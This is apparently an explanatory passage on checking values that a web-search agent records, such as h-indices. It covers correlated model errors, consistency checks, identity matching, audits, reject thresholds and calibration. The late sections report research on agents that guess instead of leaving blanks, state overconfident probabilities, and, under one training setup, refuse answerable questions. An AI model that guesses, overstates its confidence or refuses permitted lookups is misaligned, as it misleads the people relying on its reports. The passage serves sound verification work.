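A majority vote gets three of the five wrong because source 3's answers are in effect counted three times. Dong and colleagues detect the copying from shared errors. A question has one correct answer but many wrong ones, so two independent sources will often agree on the correct answer but rarely on the same wrong one.

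Their formula works like the calculation for identity clues. If independent sources are wrong 10% of the time, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 70% of its values, then each wrong value that two sources share multiplies the odds of copying by about 70. Each correct value they share multiplies the odds by only 1.08, and each difference between them multiplies the odds by 0.3. Under these assumptions, two independent sources share a wrong value in 0.1% of cases, and a source and its copier do so in 7%, as in the example with two runs.

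This method seems circular, because detecting the copying requires knowing which values are wrong, and the copying hides them. The program therefore estimates the correct values, uses them to estimate which sources copied from which, gives copied values less weight, and repeats. In the example, ignoring sources 4 and 5 corrects the answers for DeWitt and Halevy. Giving more weight to source 1, which by then looks the most accurate, corrects the answer for Carey.

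The approach needs many values from each source, because one shared h-index says very little about whether sources copied each other. Checking for copying also doesn't reveal that the sources describe a namesake. The namesake's university page, conference biography and Google Scholar profile might all give an h-index of 19 without any copying. All three would be correct, and their agreement would be good evidence that the namesake's h-index is 19.

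### Models that make the same mistakes

A second model from another company may not be an independent check, because models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (71 models) and one run by Hugging Face (349 models). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM, compared with 33% for random choice, and 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with 13% for random choice.

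If we replace "one time in ten" with 60% in the example with two runs, both runs agree on a wrong answer 0.6% of the time instead of 0.1%. This still assumes that the models fail on the same questions only by chance, which is probably false because some questions are harder than others.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem when choosing a checker, since the best models are the obvious choice. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

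They also had models judge other models' answers. A judge that had made the same mistake marked the wrong answer as correct, so every judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.

Multiple-choice tests exaggerate how often models agree on a wrong answer because they offer only a few wrong answers, whereas a wrong h-index could be almost any small number. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) avoids this by asking 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. The models tended to miss on the same questions and in the same direction. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 when a few extreme questions had less influence. Single answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for single answers from different models. Changing the model therefore reduced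 the correlation, but left it far above the zero expected from independent errors.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a committee, fitted to votes from 28 language models on four tasks. In this model, even a very large committee still makes some wrong decisions because its members' errors are correlated.

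Most of this evidence concerns what models know or how they reason, not what they read. Agents that search the web can also make the same error because they use the same search engine and open the same page. Two models with quite different training would both read 19 from the namesake's profile if they opened it.

### Learning whom to trust without knowing the answers

Agreement can still be useful without ground truth. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method uses only the pattern of agreement to estimate the correct answers and each observer's reliability. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to language models.

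The program starts with a guess at each model's reliability. It uses these guesses to calculate how probable each answer to each question is, then resets its estimate of each model's reliability to the average probability of that model's answers. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

When the models' answers are combined, a model with reliability π gets a weight of log(πm / (1 − π)), where m is one less than the number of different answers to the question. With three different answers, a model with a reliability of 0.9 has a weight of 2.89 and one with a reliability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.69, so one reliable model can outvote four weaker ones.

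Rozza and colleagues tried this with nine small models on 1,560 questions. A plain majority vote scored 63.0%. Counting how often each model gave each answer over repeated samples, with equal weights, raised the score to 71.4%, and using the estimated weights raised it to 76.9%. The same rule with reliabilities measured from known answers scored 76.2%, a difference that is not statistically significant. On questions where at least one model had the right answer but it was not the clear favourite, the method scored 55.5%, compared with 6.2% for the majority vote.

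So a checker can learn which models to trust without an answer key, which is good evidence against dismissing agreement altogether. But the method assumes that the models' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed. The models agreed on wrong answers more often than this assumption allows, and an extended version of the method that tried to account for shared errors was slightly less accurate.

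The method also relies on disagreement between the models. If all nine give the same answer, the program accepts it, and that question provides no information about their reliability. So if every run records the namesake's 19, the program accepts that wrong number.

### What the model's confidence is about

The program built by Rozza and colleagues also calculates how probable its chosen answer is. This probability averaged 99.1%, but only 76.9% of the answers were correct. They warn that the probabilities need adjusting before anyone uses them as a measure of confidence. That adjustment requires some known answers.

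A language model can state its confidence, but it may be rating a different claim from the one the checker wants to verify. A model that has read the namesake's profile may justifiably be 99% sure that the h-index on the page is 19, but this is only its confidence that it read the page correctly. The checker would have to ask separately how sure the model is that the profile belongs to the person in the request.

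An answer's relevance and fluency are not a reliable measure of how likely it is to be correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) had 15 recent models answer legal questions in free text, without web access, and scored the answers for relevance and correctness. The two scores had a rank correlation of −0.46, so answers that addressed the question well were, if anything, less likely to be right. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor checks whether an answer addresses the task, and this result suggests that passing such a check shouldn't count as evidence that the answer is correct.

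### Can a wrong value pass every check?

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow yet, because each comparison might miss some errors while the three together catch them all, as long as they miss different ones. This is a reasonable hope for many mis-grabs. If the model randomly copies 26 instead of 33, a second run will probably return 33, and a checker that reads the column headings may also notice the error.

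A value from a namesake's profile can pass every comparison. The page supports the value, a second run finds the same page, other websites about the namesake match it, and high confidence in the model's reading of the page is justified. The argument therefore needs a stronger second premise, that one mistake about identity can make all the comparisons succeed together. The namesake's 19 shows that this can happen.

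The argument doesn't require a check to give complete certainty. No check does, and even a person who looks up the h-index by hand can open the wrong profile. A check that multiplied the odds of a correct value by 90 would be good enough for most purposes. In the example with two runs, agreement does that if the errors are independent, but it multiplies the odds by only 1.4 if the runs often open the same wrong profile. Two matching answers look the same in both cases, so the checker needs other evidence to know which factor applies.

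## Checks that find wrong values, and which error each one finds

Comparing a value with the others in its record helps catch values taken from the wrong field, but to detect a record that belongs to the wrong person, the agent needs information about the intended person from outside that record.

### Relations between the numbers on a profile

Four invariants follow from the definitions of the metrics, and a program can test them without knowing the correct h-index:

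- The h-index is no larger than the number of papers, because an h-index of h requires at least h papers.
- The square of the h-index is no larger than the total number of citations, because h papers with at least h citations each have at least h × h between them.
- If the h-index is 10 or more, the i10-index is at least as large. Each of the h papers then has at least ten citations, so it counts towards the i10-index too.
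- The recent h-index is no larger than the all-years one, because no paper can have more citations from the past five years than it has in total.

When an author's h-index h is below 10, their i10-index can't exceed h. If it did, at least h + 1 papers would have ten or more citations each, which would make the h-index at least h + 1.

The invented profile has 96 papers and 4,812 citations. The table applies the limits on papers and citations to the seven wrong values that a mis-grab could produce from the profile.

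| Recorded h-index | At most 96? | Its square | Square at most 4,812? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,812 | No | 23,155,344 | No |
| 2,950 | No | 8,702,500 | No |
| 2021 | No | 4,084,441 | No |
| 96 | Yes | 9,216 | No |
| 41 | Yes | 1,681 | Yes |
| 38 | Yes | 1,444 | Yes |
| 26 | Yes | 676 | Yes |

Together the two limits exclude anything above 69. That removes four of the seven values, but those four already looked odd, and the other three (41, 38 and 26) pass.

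The limits are more useful for people with few citations. A researcher with 12 papers and 90 citations can't have an h-index above 9, so a recorded 11 would fail the check, even though 11 is an ordinary h-index.

### Collecting more than one number

An agent that needs only the h-index should still record the numbers around it. Suppose it swaps two rows and records an h-index of 41 and an i10-index of 33. An h-index of 41 requires an i10-index of at least 41, so the pair fails the check. If the agent had recorded only the 41, the check could not have caught the error. The rule for the recent h-index catches swapped columns in the same way.

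Copying 41 into both fields passes the check, because the two metrics can be equal. But both can be 41 only if none of the papers has between 10 and 40 citations, which would be strange for someone with 96 papers. A program could flag equal values for review without rejecting them.

Some retrieval errors don't break the expected relations between the metrics. If the agent takes every number from the "Since 2021" column, it gets 2,950 citations, an h-index of 26 and an i10-index of 38. These numbers are consistent with each other because they are the correct metrics for a different period.

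The list of papers provides a stricter test, which rules out all seven wrong values. With the papers sorted from most to least cited, an h-index of h is correct only if paper number h has at least h citations and the next paper has at most h. An h-index of 26 is too low because the top 33 papers, including the 27th, all have at least 33 citations. An h-index of 38 is too high because no paper after the 33rd has more than 33.

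It also takes more work, because the agent may have to load more of the list and has to read two more numbers correctly. If it misreads a citation count, the correct value of 33 can fail the check.

All these tests assume the numbers come from one source at one time. Google Scholar's h-index of 33 would fail a check against a paper count of 30 from a database that indexes fewer of the researcher's papers, though neither number is wrong.

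### A namesake's record passes every test

Here is an invented profile for the namesake whose h-index is 19. It lists 44 papers.

| | All | Since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 1,530 | 870 |
| h-index | 19 | 15 |
| i10-index | 27 | 21 |

The h-index of 19 is below 44, the i10-index is larger than the h-index, and the recent h-index is smaller. The total citations are 4.2 times the square of the h-index (361), within the range that Hirsch found usual. The list of papers would also confirm the 19.

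Collecting more fields from this profile can't help, because the invariants hold for any list of papers, whoever wrote them, including the list in a merged profile.

Checking whether related metrics are consistent can sometimes reveal that an agent has combined two people's profiles. If the agent takes an h-index of 33 from the right profile and an i10-index of 27 from a namesake's, the pair fails the check, because an h-index of 33 requires at least 33 papers with 33 or more citations each, and all of those papers count toward the i10-index.

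### Older methods for extractors that fail silently

Programmers were looking for silent extraction failures in the 1990s. Kushmerick and Thomas (2003), in *Adaptive information extraction*, describe a wrapper for a page that lists four countries and their telephone codes. It takes bold text as the country and italic text as the code. If the site adds the heading "Country code list" in bold, the wrapper will record that heading as a country with Congo's code, 242, and leave out Congo. It will still get Egypt, Belize and Spain right.

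Careful design can make such failures rarer. *Web Data Extraction, Applications and Techniques* (Ferrara, De Meo and colleagues, 2012) describes a method that compares several rules for finding the same value and keeps the one that page changes are least likely to break. But some wrappers will still break, and those failures have to be detected.

A regression test looks for faults by repeating an old request and comparing the new output with the old. This works badly on the web because, as Kushmerick (2002) points out in *Gleaning answers from the web*, the content can change as well as the formatting. For example, a share price that differs from last week's doesn't show that the wrapper is broken.

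RAPTURE, the program that Kushmerick (1999) introduced in *Regression Testing for Wrapper Maintenance*, tests whether a wrapper's new output resembles its old output, without requiring an exact match. Suppose a wrapper that extracts the change in Microsoft's share price returns +3.10 one day, −0.61 another, and then the HTML code for an advertising image. The two numbers differ but share a form that the image code lacks, so the wrapper has probably failed.

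RAPTURE uses output from a period when the wrapper works to calculate, for each field, the mean and variance of simple features, such as the number of words, their average length, and the share of characters that are digits or HTML code. It then estimates how probable the new output's features are if the wrapper still works, and reports a failure if the combined probability is too low. In tests on 27 websites, Kushmerick found it substantially better than standard regression testing.

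Lerman, Minton and Knoblock (2003), in *Wrapper Maintenance*, added patterns for how a field usually begins. Their program learns, for example, that street addresses start with a number followed by a capitalised word. It keeps only patterns that occur more often than chance would explain. In their example, all five addresses have a second capitalised word after the first, which they estimate would happen by chance with a probability of about 0.0002.

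They monitored 27 wrappers from May 1999 to March 2000. Every seven to ten days they ran the same 15 to 30 queries for each wrapper (with updated dates for a hotel site) and compared the results with its last correct output. They checked all 438 comparisons by hand and found 37 real changes in the output, seven of which came from edits to the wrappers themselves.

| | Program reported a change | Program reported no change |
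|---|---|---|
| Real change | 35 | 2 |
| No real change | 13 | 388 |

The program found 95% of the changes, and 73% of its alarms were justified. Many of the false alarms came from web addresses with embedded session codes or from overly specific patterns. One occurred because the unit for a country's area was written as "sq km" instead of "km2", and another because far more share prices had risen that day than on the day the program learned from.

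When Lerman and colleagues ran the program on 278 of the comparisons without the patterns, using only general features such as the share of digits, it found just 55% of the changes. Kushmerick had found that the share of HTML code alone could reveal almost every change on his sites, but it missed 17 changes in Lerman and colleagues' data.

### Where format checks stop working

To compare old and new output, Lerman and colleagues use a statistic from the chi-squared test:

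q = Σ (t − e)² / e, summed over all features

For a pattern, t is the number of new values that match it, and e is the number expected to match, based on earlier, correct output. If q is above a threshold, the program reports a failure.

Suppose an agent records the h-indices of the same 30 researchers every week, and the correct output has 27 two-digit numbers and 3 one-digit numbers. With only these two features and the significance level that Lerman and colleagues chose, the threshold is 10.8. The table shows three hypothetical faults.

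| Fault | Two-digit numbers | One-digit numbers | q | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's citation count | 0 | 0 | 30 | Yes |
| Everyone's recent h-index | 24 | 6 | 3.3 | No |
| One citation count, 29 correct values | 26 | 3 | 0.04 | No |

The program would detect the error if the agent copied everyone's citation count, but not if it copied everyone's recent h-index, which has much the same format. It would also miss a single absurd value among 29 correct ones, because it checks the batch as a whole. The limit on citations would catch that value.

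Lerman and colleagues had trouble with fields that share a format when they tried to repair broken wrappers automatically. Their program searched a page for text that resembled the old values. On a stock-quote site, it sometimes took the opening price or the day's high instead of the current price, and on a weather site it took the high or low temperature instead of the current one. The repaired rules had an average precision of 0.90 across all fields, but only 0.46 for the current share price and 0.36 for the current temperature.

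MAVERIC, a later system described in *Mapping Maintenance for Data Integration Systems* (McCann, AlShebli and colleagues, 2005), also tests relations between fields, such as whether a house's floor area is no larger than its plot. It combines these tests with others for format, page layout and changes over time, and gives less weight to tests that contribute to wrong decisions during training. On 114 sources in six subject areas, its basic version scored 4 to 19 F1 points higher than Lerman and colleagues' method at detecting failures. The paper doesn't report how much of that improvement came from testing relations between fields.

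One failure that MAVERIC missed closely resembles a swap of the two h-index columns. A redesigned page swapped the positions of the order date and the shipping date, so the wrapper put each date in the other's field. Both dates had the same format, and MAVERIC accepted them. McCann and colleagues suggest adding a rule that the shipping date can't be earlier than the order date.

### What carries over to language models

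RAPTURE examines only the output, so it works whether a fixed rule or a language model extracted the values. A team could have its agent read the same profiles every week and compare both the values and their format with earlier, correct results. An h-index rarely falls, so if most values in the column drop between two runs, the agent has probably started reading the recent figures.

McCann and colleagues also tested their wrappers on saved pages they had changed, for instance by reordering the fields or turning "$185,000" into "$185K". A team could test an agent's checks the same way, by rewording "Since 2021" or deleting the h-index row in some saved profiles, running the agent, and counting how many of the resulting errors get past the checks.

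Other parts of the method are less useful now. Broken wrappers often returned HTML, but a language model is more likely to return a clean number. A broken wrapper also tends to fail on every page with the same layout, so the fault is visible in a batch, while a language model may misread one profile and read the next correctly. Format checks also need earlier output from the same site, which an agent won't have if it visits a page only once.

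Wrapper verification does not catch wrong-entity matches. A namesake's h-index has the right format, and if the agent opened the same wrong profile last week, the two results will agree.

### Checking identity from outside the record

An identity check compares the profile with facts about the person that the agent already has or can find independently. A second page with the same h-index isn't enough, because both pages could be about the same namesake.

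The best starting point is a persistent identifier, a code that stays with a person when they change their name or employer. Researchers register for an ORCID identifier themselves, while databases such as Scopus assign theirs automatically. Zhao and Chen found many cases in which Clarivate had given one person several identifiers or several people the same one. An ORCID identifier has 16 characters, and software can calculate the last one from the other 15. Comparing the calculated character with the recorded one exposes most typing errors, but a correctly formed identifier can still belong to a namesake.

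The identifier has to come from the request or from a page that the agent has already matched to the right person. If the agent finds the identifier by searching for the name, it may get a namesake's. The agent must also confirm that the identifier and the profile it wants to use belong to the same person. When a Google Scholar profile doesn't mention the ORCID identifier, the agent can compare the papers on the profile with those on the ORCID record.

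Even one paper the person is known to have written is strong evidence that a profile is theirs. Suppose the right person's profile lists the paper 95% of the time, and a namesake's profile lists it by mistake once in 10,000 times. Finding the paper multiplies the odds that the profile is the right one by 9,500. If 400 people share the name, the probability rises from 0.0025 to 0.96, compared with 0.26 for a matching institution. These rates are invented, and the rate of mistaken listings would be higher in a database that often merges different people's profiles.

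A merged profile can contain the known paper and dozens by someone else, so the agent should also look for papers that don't fit, such as a run of surgery articles on a physicist's profile.

A link to a Google Scholar profile from the researcher's own page, such as a university staff page, is also good evidence that the profile is theirs, because someone who maintains that page has connected the two. The agent still has to make sure it has the right staff page, which is harder when several people at the university share the name. A link from the profile to the staff page is weaker evidence, because the owner of a profile can link to any page.

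Co-authors help most when they work at different institutions, because colleagues from one department are overlapping clues.

Career dates are better at ruling a profile out than at confirming it. Suppose the researcher finished a doctorate in 2012, and that perhaps 2% of correct profiles and 40% of namesakes' profiles have papers from before 2002. Finding such papers then multiplies the odds of a match by 0.05, while finding none multiplies them by only 1.6. For a profile that already matches on name, institution and field, the probability would fall from 0.86 to 0.24 if it had such papers and rise to 0.91 if it didn't. Old papers can also be a sign of a merged profile.

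Finally, the agent should look for other people with the same name by searching for the name alone and with other fields or countries, not just with the university. If it finds a second profile, it can compare both with the request.

The number of namesakes also shows how much evidence the agent needs. The table uses the earlier factor of 140 for a matching institution and assumes that one of the profiles belongs to the right person.

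| People with the name | Probability of a match if the institution agrees |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.74 |
| 400 | 0.26 |

A search engine won't show every namesake, so the agent should treat the number it finds as a minimum.

None of these checks can find a mis-grab, because an agent can confirm that it has the right profile and still copy 26 instead of 33.

### Storing the label with the value

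Many of these checks need information that agents usually discard, so provenance should include more than a web address. The h-index on a linked page may have changed by the time someone looks at it again.

The next table shows what an agent could store with two wrong values, both recorded as the researcher's all-years h-index.

| Stored item | Wrong column | Namesake's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 26 | 19 |
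| Row label | h-index | h-index |
| Column heading | Since 2021 | All |
| Name on the page | As requested | As requested |
| Institution on the page | As requested | A different university |
| Source | Google Scholar | Google Scholar |
| Date read | 7 October 2026 | 7 October 2026 |

A program can reject the 26 because its column heading isn't "All". The 19 has the right labels, but the institution on its profile doesn't match the one in the request. The researcher may have moved, so this mismatch doesn't prove the profile is wrong, but it is something specific the checker can investigate.

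A program should copy the labels and surrounding text from the saved page. If the language model writes them, it may produce a likely heading instead of the one on the page, and the stored evidence will then repeat the error. For MAVERIC, McCann and colleagues similarly changed each wrapper to mark where in the HTML it found each value, so the system could detect overlapping records or fields in an unusual order.

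The saved page should include the original HTML or an image of the page, as well as the converted text. If the converter has attached "All" to the wrong column, the wrong value will still match the converted text. Storing the other profiles the agent considered, with its reasons for rejecting them, also helps. Without that list, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent compared five namesakes or just opened the first result.

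### Auditing with known answers

All the checks so far can miss errors, and only a comparison with ground truth shows how many they miss. The comparison doesn't have to cover every value.

One method is to add seeded rows, which are requests whose correct answers someone has already established by hand. The agent handles them with the other requests and cannot tell them apart. If its error rate is p, the chance that k seeded rows reveal at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At an error rate of 5%, 20 seeded rows give a 64% chance of revealing an error, and a 95% chance takes 59.

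Seeded rows are particularly good at revealing a fault that affects everything, such as a converter that starts dropping the first column. Even a few would expose it the same day. They are less useful for measuring the overall error rate, because whoever chooses them may pick well-known researchers with rare names. A useful set includes common names, people who have recently moved, and some people with no profile, for whom the right answer is a blank. Someone also has to update the answers, because h-indices change.

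To estimate the error rate of the whole table, an auditor should check a random sample of its rows. If the auditor finds no errors in 100 rows, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 2.95%, found by solving (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 for p. At any higher rate, a sample of 100 would be free of errors less than 5% of the time. For larger samples, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of rows.

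| Rows checked, no errors found | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

In a table of 2,000 rows, a 3% limit still allows about 60 wrong values. One error in the 100 would raise the limit to about 4.7%.

The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every error and that the rows are chosen at random. If the auditor notices only 80% of errors, finding none in 100 rows gives a limit of 3.7%. If the auditor checks only the first 100 rows, the audit could miss a fault that began halfway through the run.

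The auditor's procedure determines which errors the audit can find. An auditor who opens the agent's link and compares the numbers will catch a value taken from the wrong field, but will accept a 19 that belongs to a namesake, because the page does say 19. The auditor should start from the original request, identify the person without seeing the agent's answer, and only then compare the result with that answer.

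### Checking more of the common names

Wrong-entity matches are probably concentrated among people with common names, so a plain random sample will consist mostly of rows where these errors are less likely. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 rows are for people with common names, and the agent gets 10% of those wrong but only 0.5% of the others. It would then return 29 wrong values, 20 of them for people with common names.

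A random sample of 100 would include about ten common names, with a 35% chance that all ten would be correct. If the auditor instead checks 60 common names and 40 others, the chance of finding no errors among the common names falls to about 0.2%.

The auditor then has to weight the results by each group's share of the table. If 6 of the 60 common names and none of the 40 others are wrong, the raw error rate is 6%. But common names make up only a tenth of the table, so the weighted estimate is 1%. The true rate in this example is 1.45%.

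This plan leaves more uncertainty about the other rows. If a check of 40 rows finds no errors, the upper limit on their error rate is still 7.2%, so a team that is equally worried about mis-grabs should check more of the ordinary names. The team can decide which names are common from the number of profiles the agent found when it searched for namesakes.

The final table summarises which error each check can find.

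| Check | Parser mis-grab | Wrong-entity match |
|---|---|---|
| Limits from papers and citations | Finds values that are too large | No |
| Comparison with the i10-index and recent h-index | Finds many swaps | No |
| Test against the list of papers | Finds any wrong h-index, if the list is correct | No |
| Wrapper verification | Finds changes of format across a batch | No |
| Stored row and column labels | Finds the wrong row or column | No |
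| ORCID identifier or known papers | No | Yes, if they come from outside the record |
| Link from the person's own page | No | Yes, if it is the right person's page |
| Co-authors and career dates | No | Often |
| Search for namesakes | No | Finds rival profiles and shows how much evidence is needed |
| Seeded rows | Finds frequent errors | Finds frequent errors, if the rows include common names |
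| Random audit | Estimates the error rate | Only if the auditor identifies the person independently |
| Extra sampling of common names | Little extra help | Finds more errors for the same effort |

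## When an agent should leave a value blank

After these checks, an agent will still have some values that are probably right but that it can't confirm. It can record each one anyway, or leave the cell blank and give a reason.

### The reject rule

How sure the agent should be depends on how much a wrong value costs compared with a blank. Let p be the probability that the value is correct, b the cost of a blank and e the cost of an error, and suppose that a correct value costs nothing. Recording the value then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × e, while a blank always costs b. Recording is cheaper when (1 − p) × e is less than b, which is the same as:

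p > 1 − b/e

An agent should leave a value blank when its probability of being right is below a threshold, which depends on how much worse an error is than a blank. C. K. Chow analysed this rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems, which can reject an input they are unsure about. The threshold is 0.9 if an error is ten times as bad as a blank, and zero if an error is no worse than a blank, in which case the agent should always answer.

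In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) derive the same rule for training search agents. They award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a refusal, and deduct λ points for a wrong answer, which gives a threshold of λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 9, the threshold is again 0.9.

The next table applies the rule to the researcher who shares a name with 399 others.

| Clues that agree | Probability of a match | Error costs 2 blanks | 10 blanks | 100 blanks |
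|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and institution | 0.26 | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Name, institution and field | 0.86 | Record | Blank | Blank |
| All of these and a co-author, if the clues overlap | 0.93 | Record | Record | Blank |
| All of these and a co-author, if the clues are independent | above 0.999 | Record | Record | Record |

The evidence in the last two rows is identical. When an error counts as much as 100 blanks, the agent's decision depends entirely on whether it treats the clues as independent.

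These are only the probabilities that the profile belongs to the right person, and the agent could still copy the wrong number from it. If the probability of a match is 0.93 and the agent reads the right field 95% of the time, the recorded value is correct with a probability of about 0.88, just below the 0.9 threshold that applies when one error is as bad as ten blanks.

The requester should specify how many times worse a wrong value is than a blank, because that depends on what the table is for. If a hiring committee uses the h-indices to choose whom to interview, an applicant could lose the job because of an error, while someone could fill in a blank within minutes. In a study of the median h-index of 2,000 people, one wrong value would hardly change the result.

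The rule also leaves out a third option, which is to keep searching. An agent with a 0.86 match should look for the co-author before leaving the value blank, as long as the likely benefit outweighs the effort of searching.

### What a stricter threshold costs

Two figures describe how an agent performs when it can leave values blank. Coverage is the share of requested values it fills in, and the selective error rate is the share of filled-in values that are wrong.

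Suppose an agent has 1,000 values to find and knows the exact probability that each one is correct: 0.99 for 600 of them, 0.95 for 200, 0.80 for 100, and 0.30 for the last 100. The total penalty in the table is 1 for each blank plus 10 for each error.

| Threshold | Filled in | Wrong | Coverage | Selective error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 106 | 100% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
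| 0.5 | 900 | 36 | 90% | 4.0% | 460 |
| 0.9 | 800 | 16 | 80% | 2.0% | 360 |
| 0.98 | 600 | 6 | 60% | 1.0% | 460 |

The total penalty is lowest at a threshold of 0.9, as the rule predicts. The first 100 blanks remove 70 wrong values, but the next 100 remove only 20, along with 80 correct ones. At 0.9, 110 of the 200 blanks replace correct values, so anyone who checks them by hand will probably think the agent is too cautious.

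An agent can get a selective error rate of zero by filling in only one value it is sure of, so the rate means little without the coverage.

*K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a set of difficult web-search questions about Korea, provides real figures for both measures. It compares GPT-5.5's answers on 60 questions with those of native Korean speakers, who had 30 minutes per question and could use search engines but not language models.

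| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Coverage | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 7 | 44 | 27% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26 | 24 | 10 | 83% | 48% |

GPT-5.5 gave almost three times as many correct answers as the people did, but also more than three times as many wrong ones. If an error is exactly twice as bad as a blank, the two did equally well. If it is any worse than that, the people did better, and if it is ten times as bad, leaving all 60 answers blank would have been best.

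The comparison is limited because the people left answers blank when they ran out of time, not because they doubted their answers. Half of the questions also came from a set designed to make language models fail, so error rates on simple lookups should be much lower.

### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

The reject rule needs a probability, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the agent how sure it is. An agent is well calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bands by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band.

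Search agents are overconfident. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 on BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. When the models' stated confidence was 90% to 94%, their answers were right at most 53% of the time.

Answers given with less than 70% confidence were almost never right, while those above 95% were right more than twice as often as the average answer. The scores could therefore rank answers by reliability, even though they were far too high as probabilities. *K-BrowseComp* shows that newer models are also overconfident. Each model below answered 300 questions and could make up to ten searches per question.

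| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 31.9 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.7% | 27.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.0% | 17.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 11.3% | 56.6 points |

If GPT-5.5's calibration error came entirely from overconfidence, its average confidence was 78%, but only 46% of its answers were right. It was the most accurate model tested, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro was better calibrated. Stronger models have appeared since, and their calibration may differ.

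Access to search may make calibration worse. In *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese benchmark modelled on BrowseComp, DeepSeek-R1's calibration error rose from 59% to 65% when it could search, and the original BrowseComp found the same trend. The latest version of Kale's *Look It Up* (2025) reports tests from August 2026 on 783 factual questions. With search, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 90.7%, but its calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.17. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 86.8% and its calibration error from 0.08 to 0.21.

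Kale concludes that search makes models overconfident, but the figures don't quite support this. A model that is right 90.7% of the time and assigns 100% confidence to every answer would have a calibration error of only 0.093. So GPT-5 must have been underconfident about some answers, unless the calibration figures cover only some of the questions. Either way, Kale's advice not to rely on stated confidence alone is sensible.

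*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence was consistently higher than their success rate. It suggests that agents tend to justify an action they have already chosen instead of criticising it. Like Ou and colleagues' results, these findings support using confidence scores for ranking, but not as probabilities without recalibration.

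To recalibrate the scores, a team needs answers it already knows to be right or wrong. It finds how often the agent was right at each level of confidence and uses that frequency as the probability. One standard method, isotonic regression, also ensures that a higher stated confidence never produces a lower probability. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the method reduced the calibration error of models' stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. Those models were not searching the web, so search agents might benefit less.

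The seeded rows from an audit could supply the known answers, but a useful recalibration needs many of them. Even if every answer in a confidence band is right, the team needs 29 answers to show with 95% confidence that the band's accuracy is above 0.9.

The team should also recalibrate separately for common names. Suppose that when an agent is 95% sure, it is right 97% of the time for people with rare names but only 60% of the time for people with common names, who make up a tenth of the total. Overall, it is right 93% of the time, so with a threshold of 0.9 it would record all these values, even though 40% of those for people with common names are wrong.

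### Why agents guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way developers test models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can raise the score but can't lower it, so a model that always guesses will beat an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. In terms of the reject rule, an error is penalized no more than a blank, so the threshold is zero.

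"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Yang, Zeng and Li show that this kind of scoring can greatly reduce how often a search agent refuses to answer. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a common method that rewards only exact matches to the correct answer. They then deleted the passages containing the answers to some test questions. The untrained model refused 47% of those questions, but after at most 100 training steps the trained versions refused only 3% to 14%.

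The refusals also depended little on whether the evidence was there. Every model tested refused only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when it was missing.

GRPO, a popular method for training models, includes a standard step that can cancel out the size of the penalty for wrong answers. GRPO samples several answers to the same question, subtracts their average score from each score, and divides the results by the standard deviation. Suppose the model refuses twice and answers wrongly six times. With a penalty of 1, the scores are 0 and −1, and with a penalty of 9 they are 0 and −9. Both penalties end up giving 1.73 for each refusal and −0.58 for each wrong answer, so the model can't learn from such a group how much worse an error is than a blank.

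This can also make a model refuse far too often. With a penalty of 0.1, the threshold is about 0.09, so the model should answer almost everything, but it refused 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Yang, Zeng and Li leave out the division, which preserves the difference between small and large penalties.

Instructions can also encourage guessing. Ou and colleagues told their agents to "assume all questions can be answered" and never to reply that they couldn't find an answer. That is reasonable for a benchmark in which every question has an answer. But when an agent is filling in a table of researchers and some have no profile, the same instruction can lead it to use the profile of someone with the same name.

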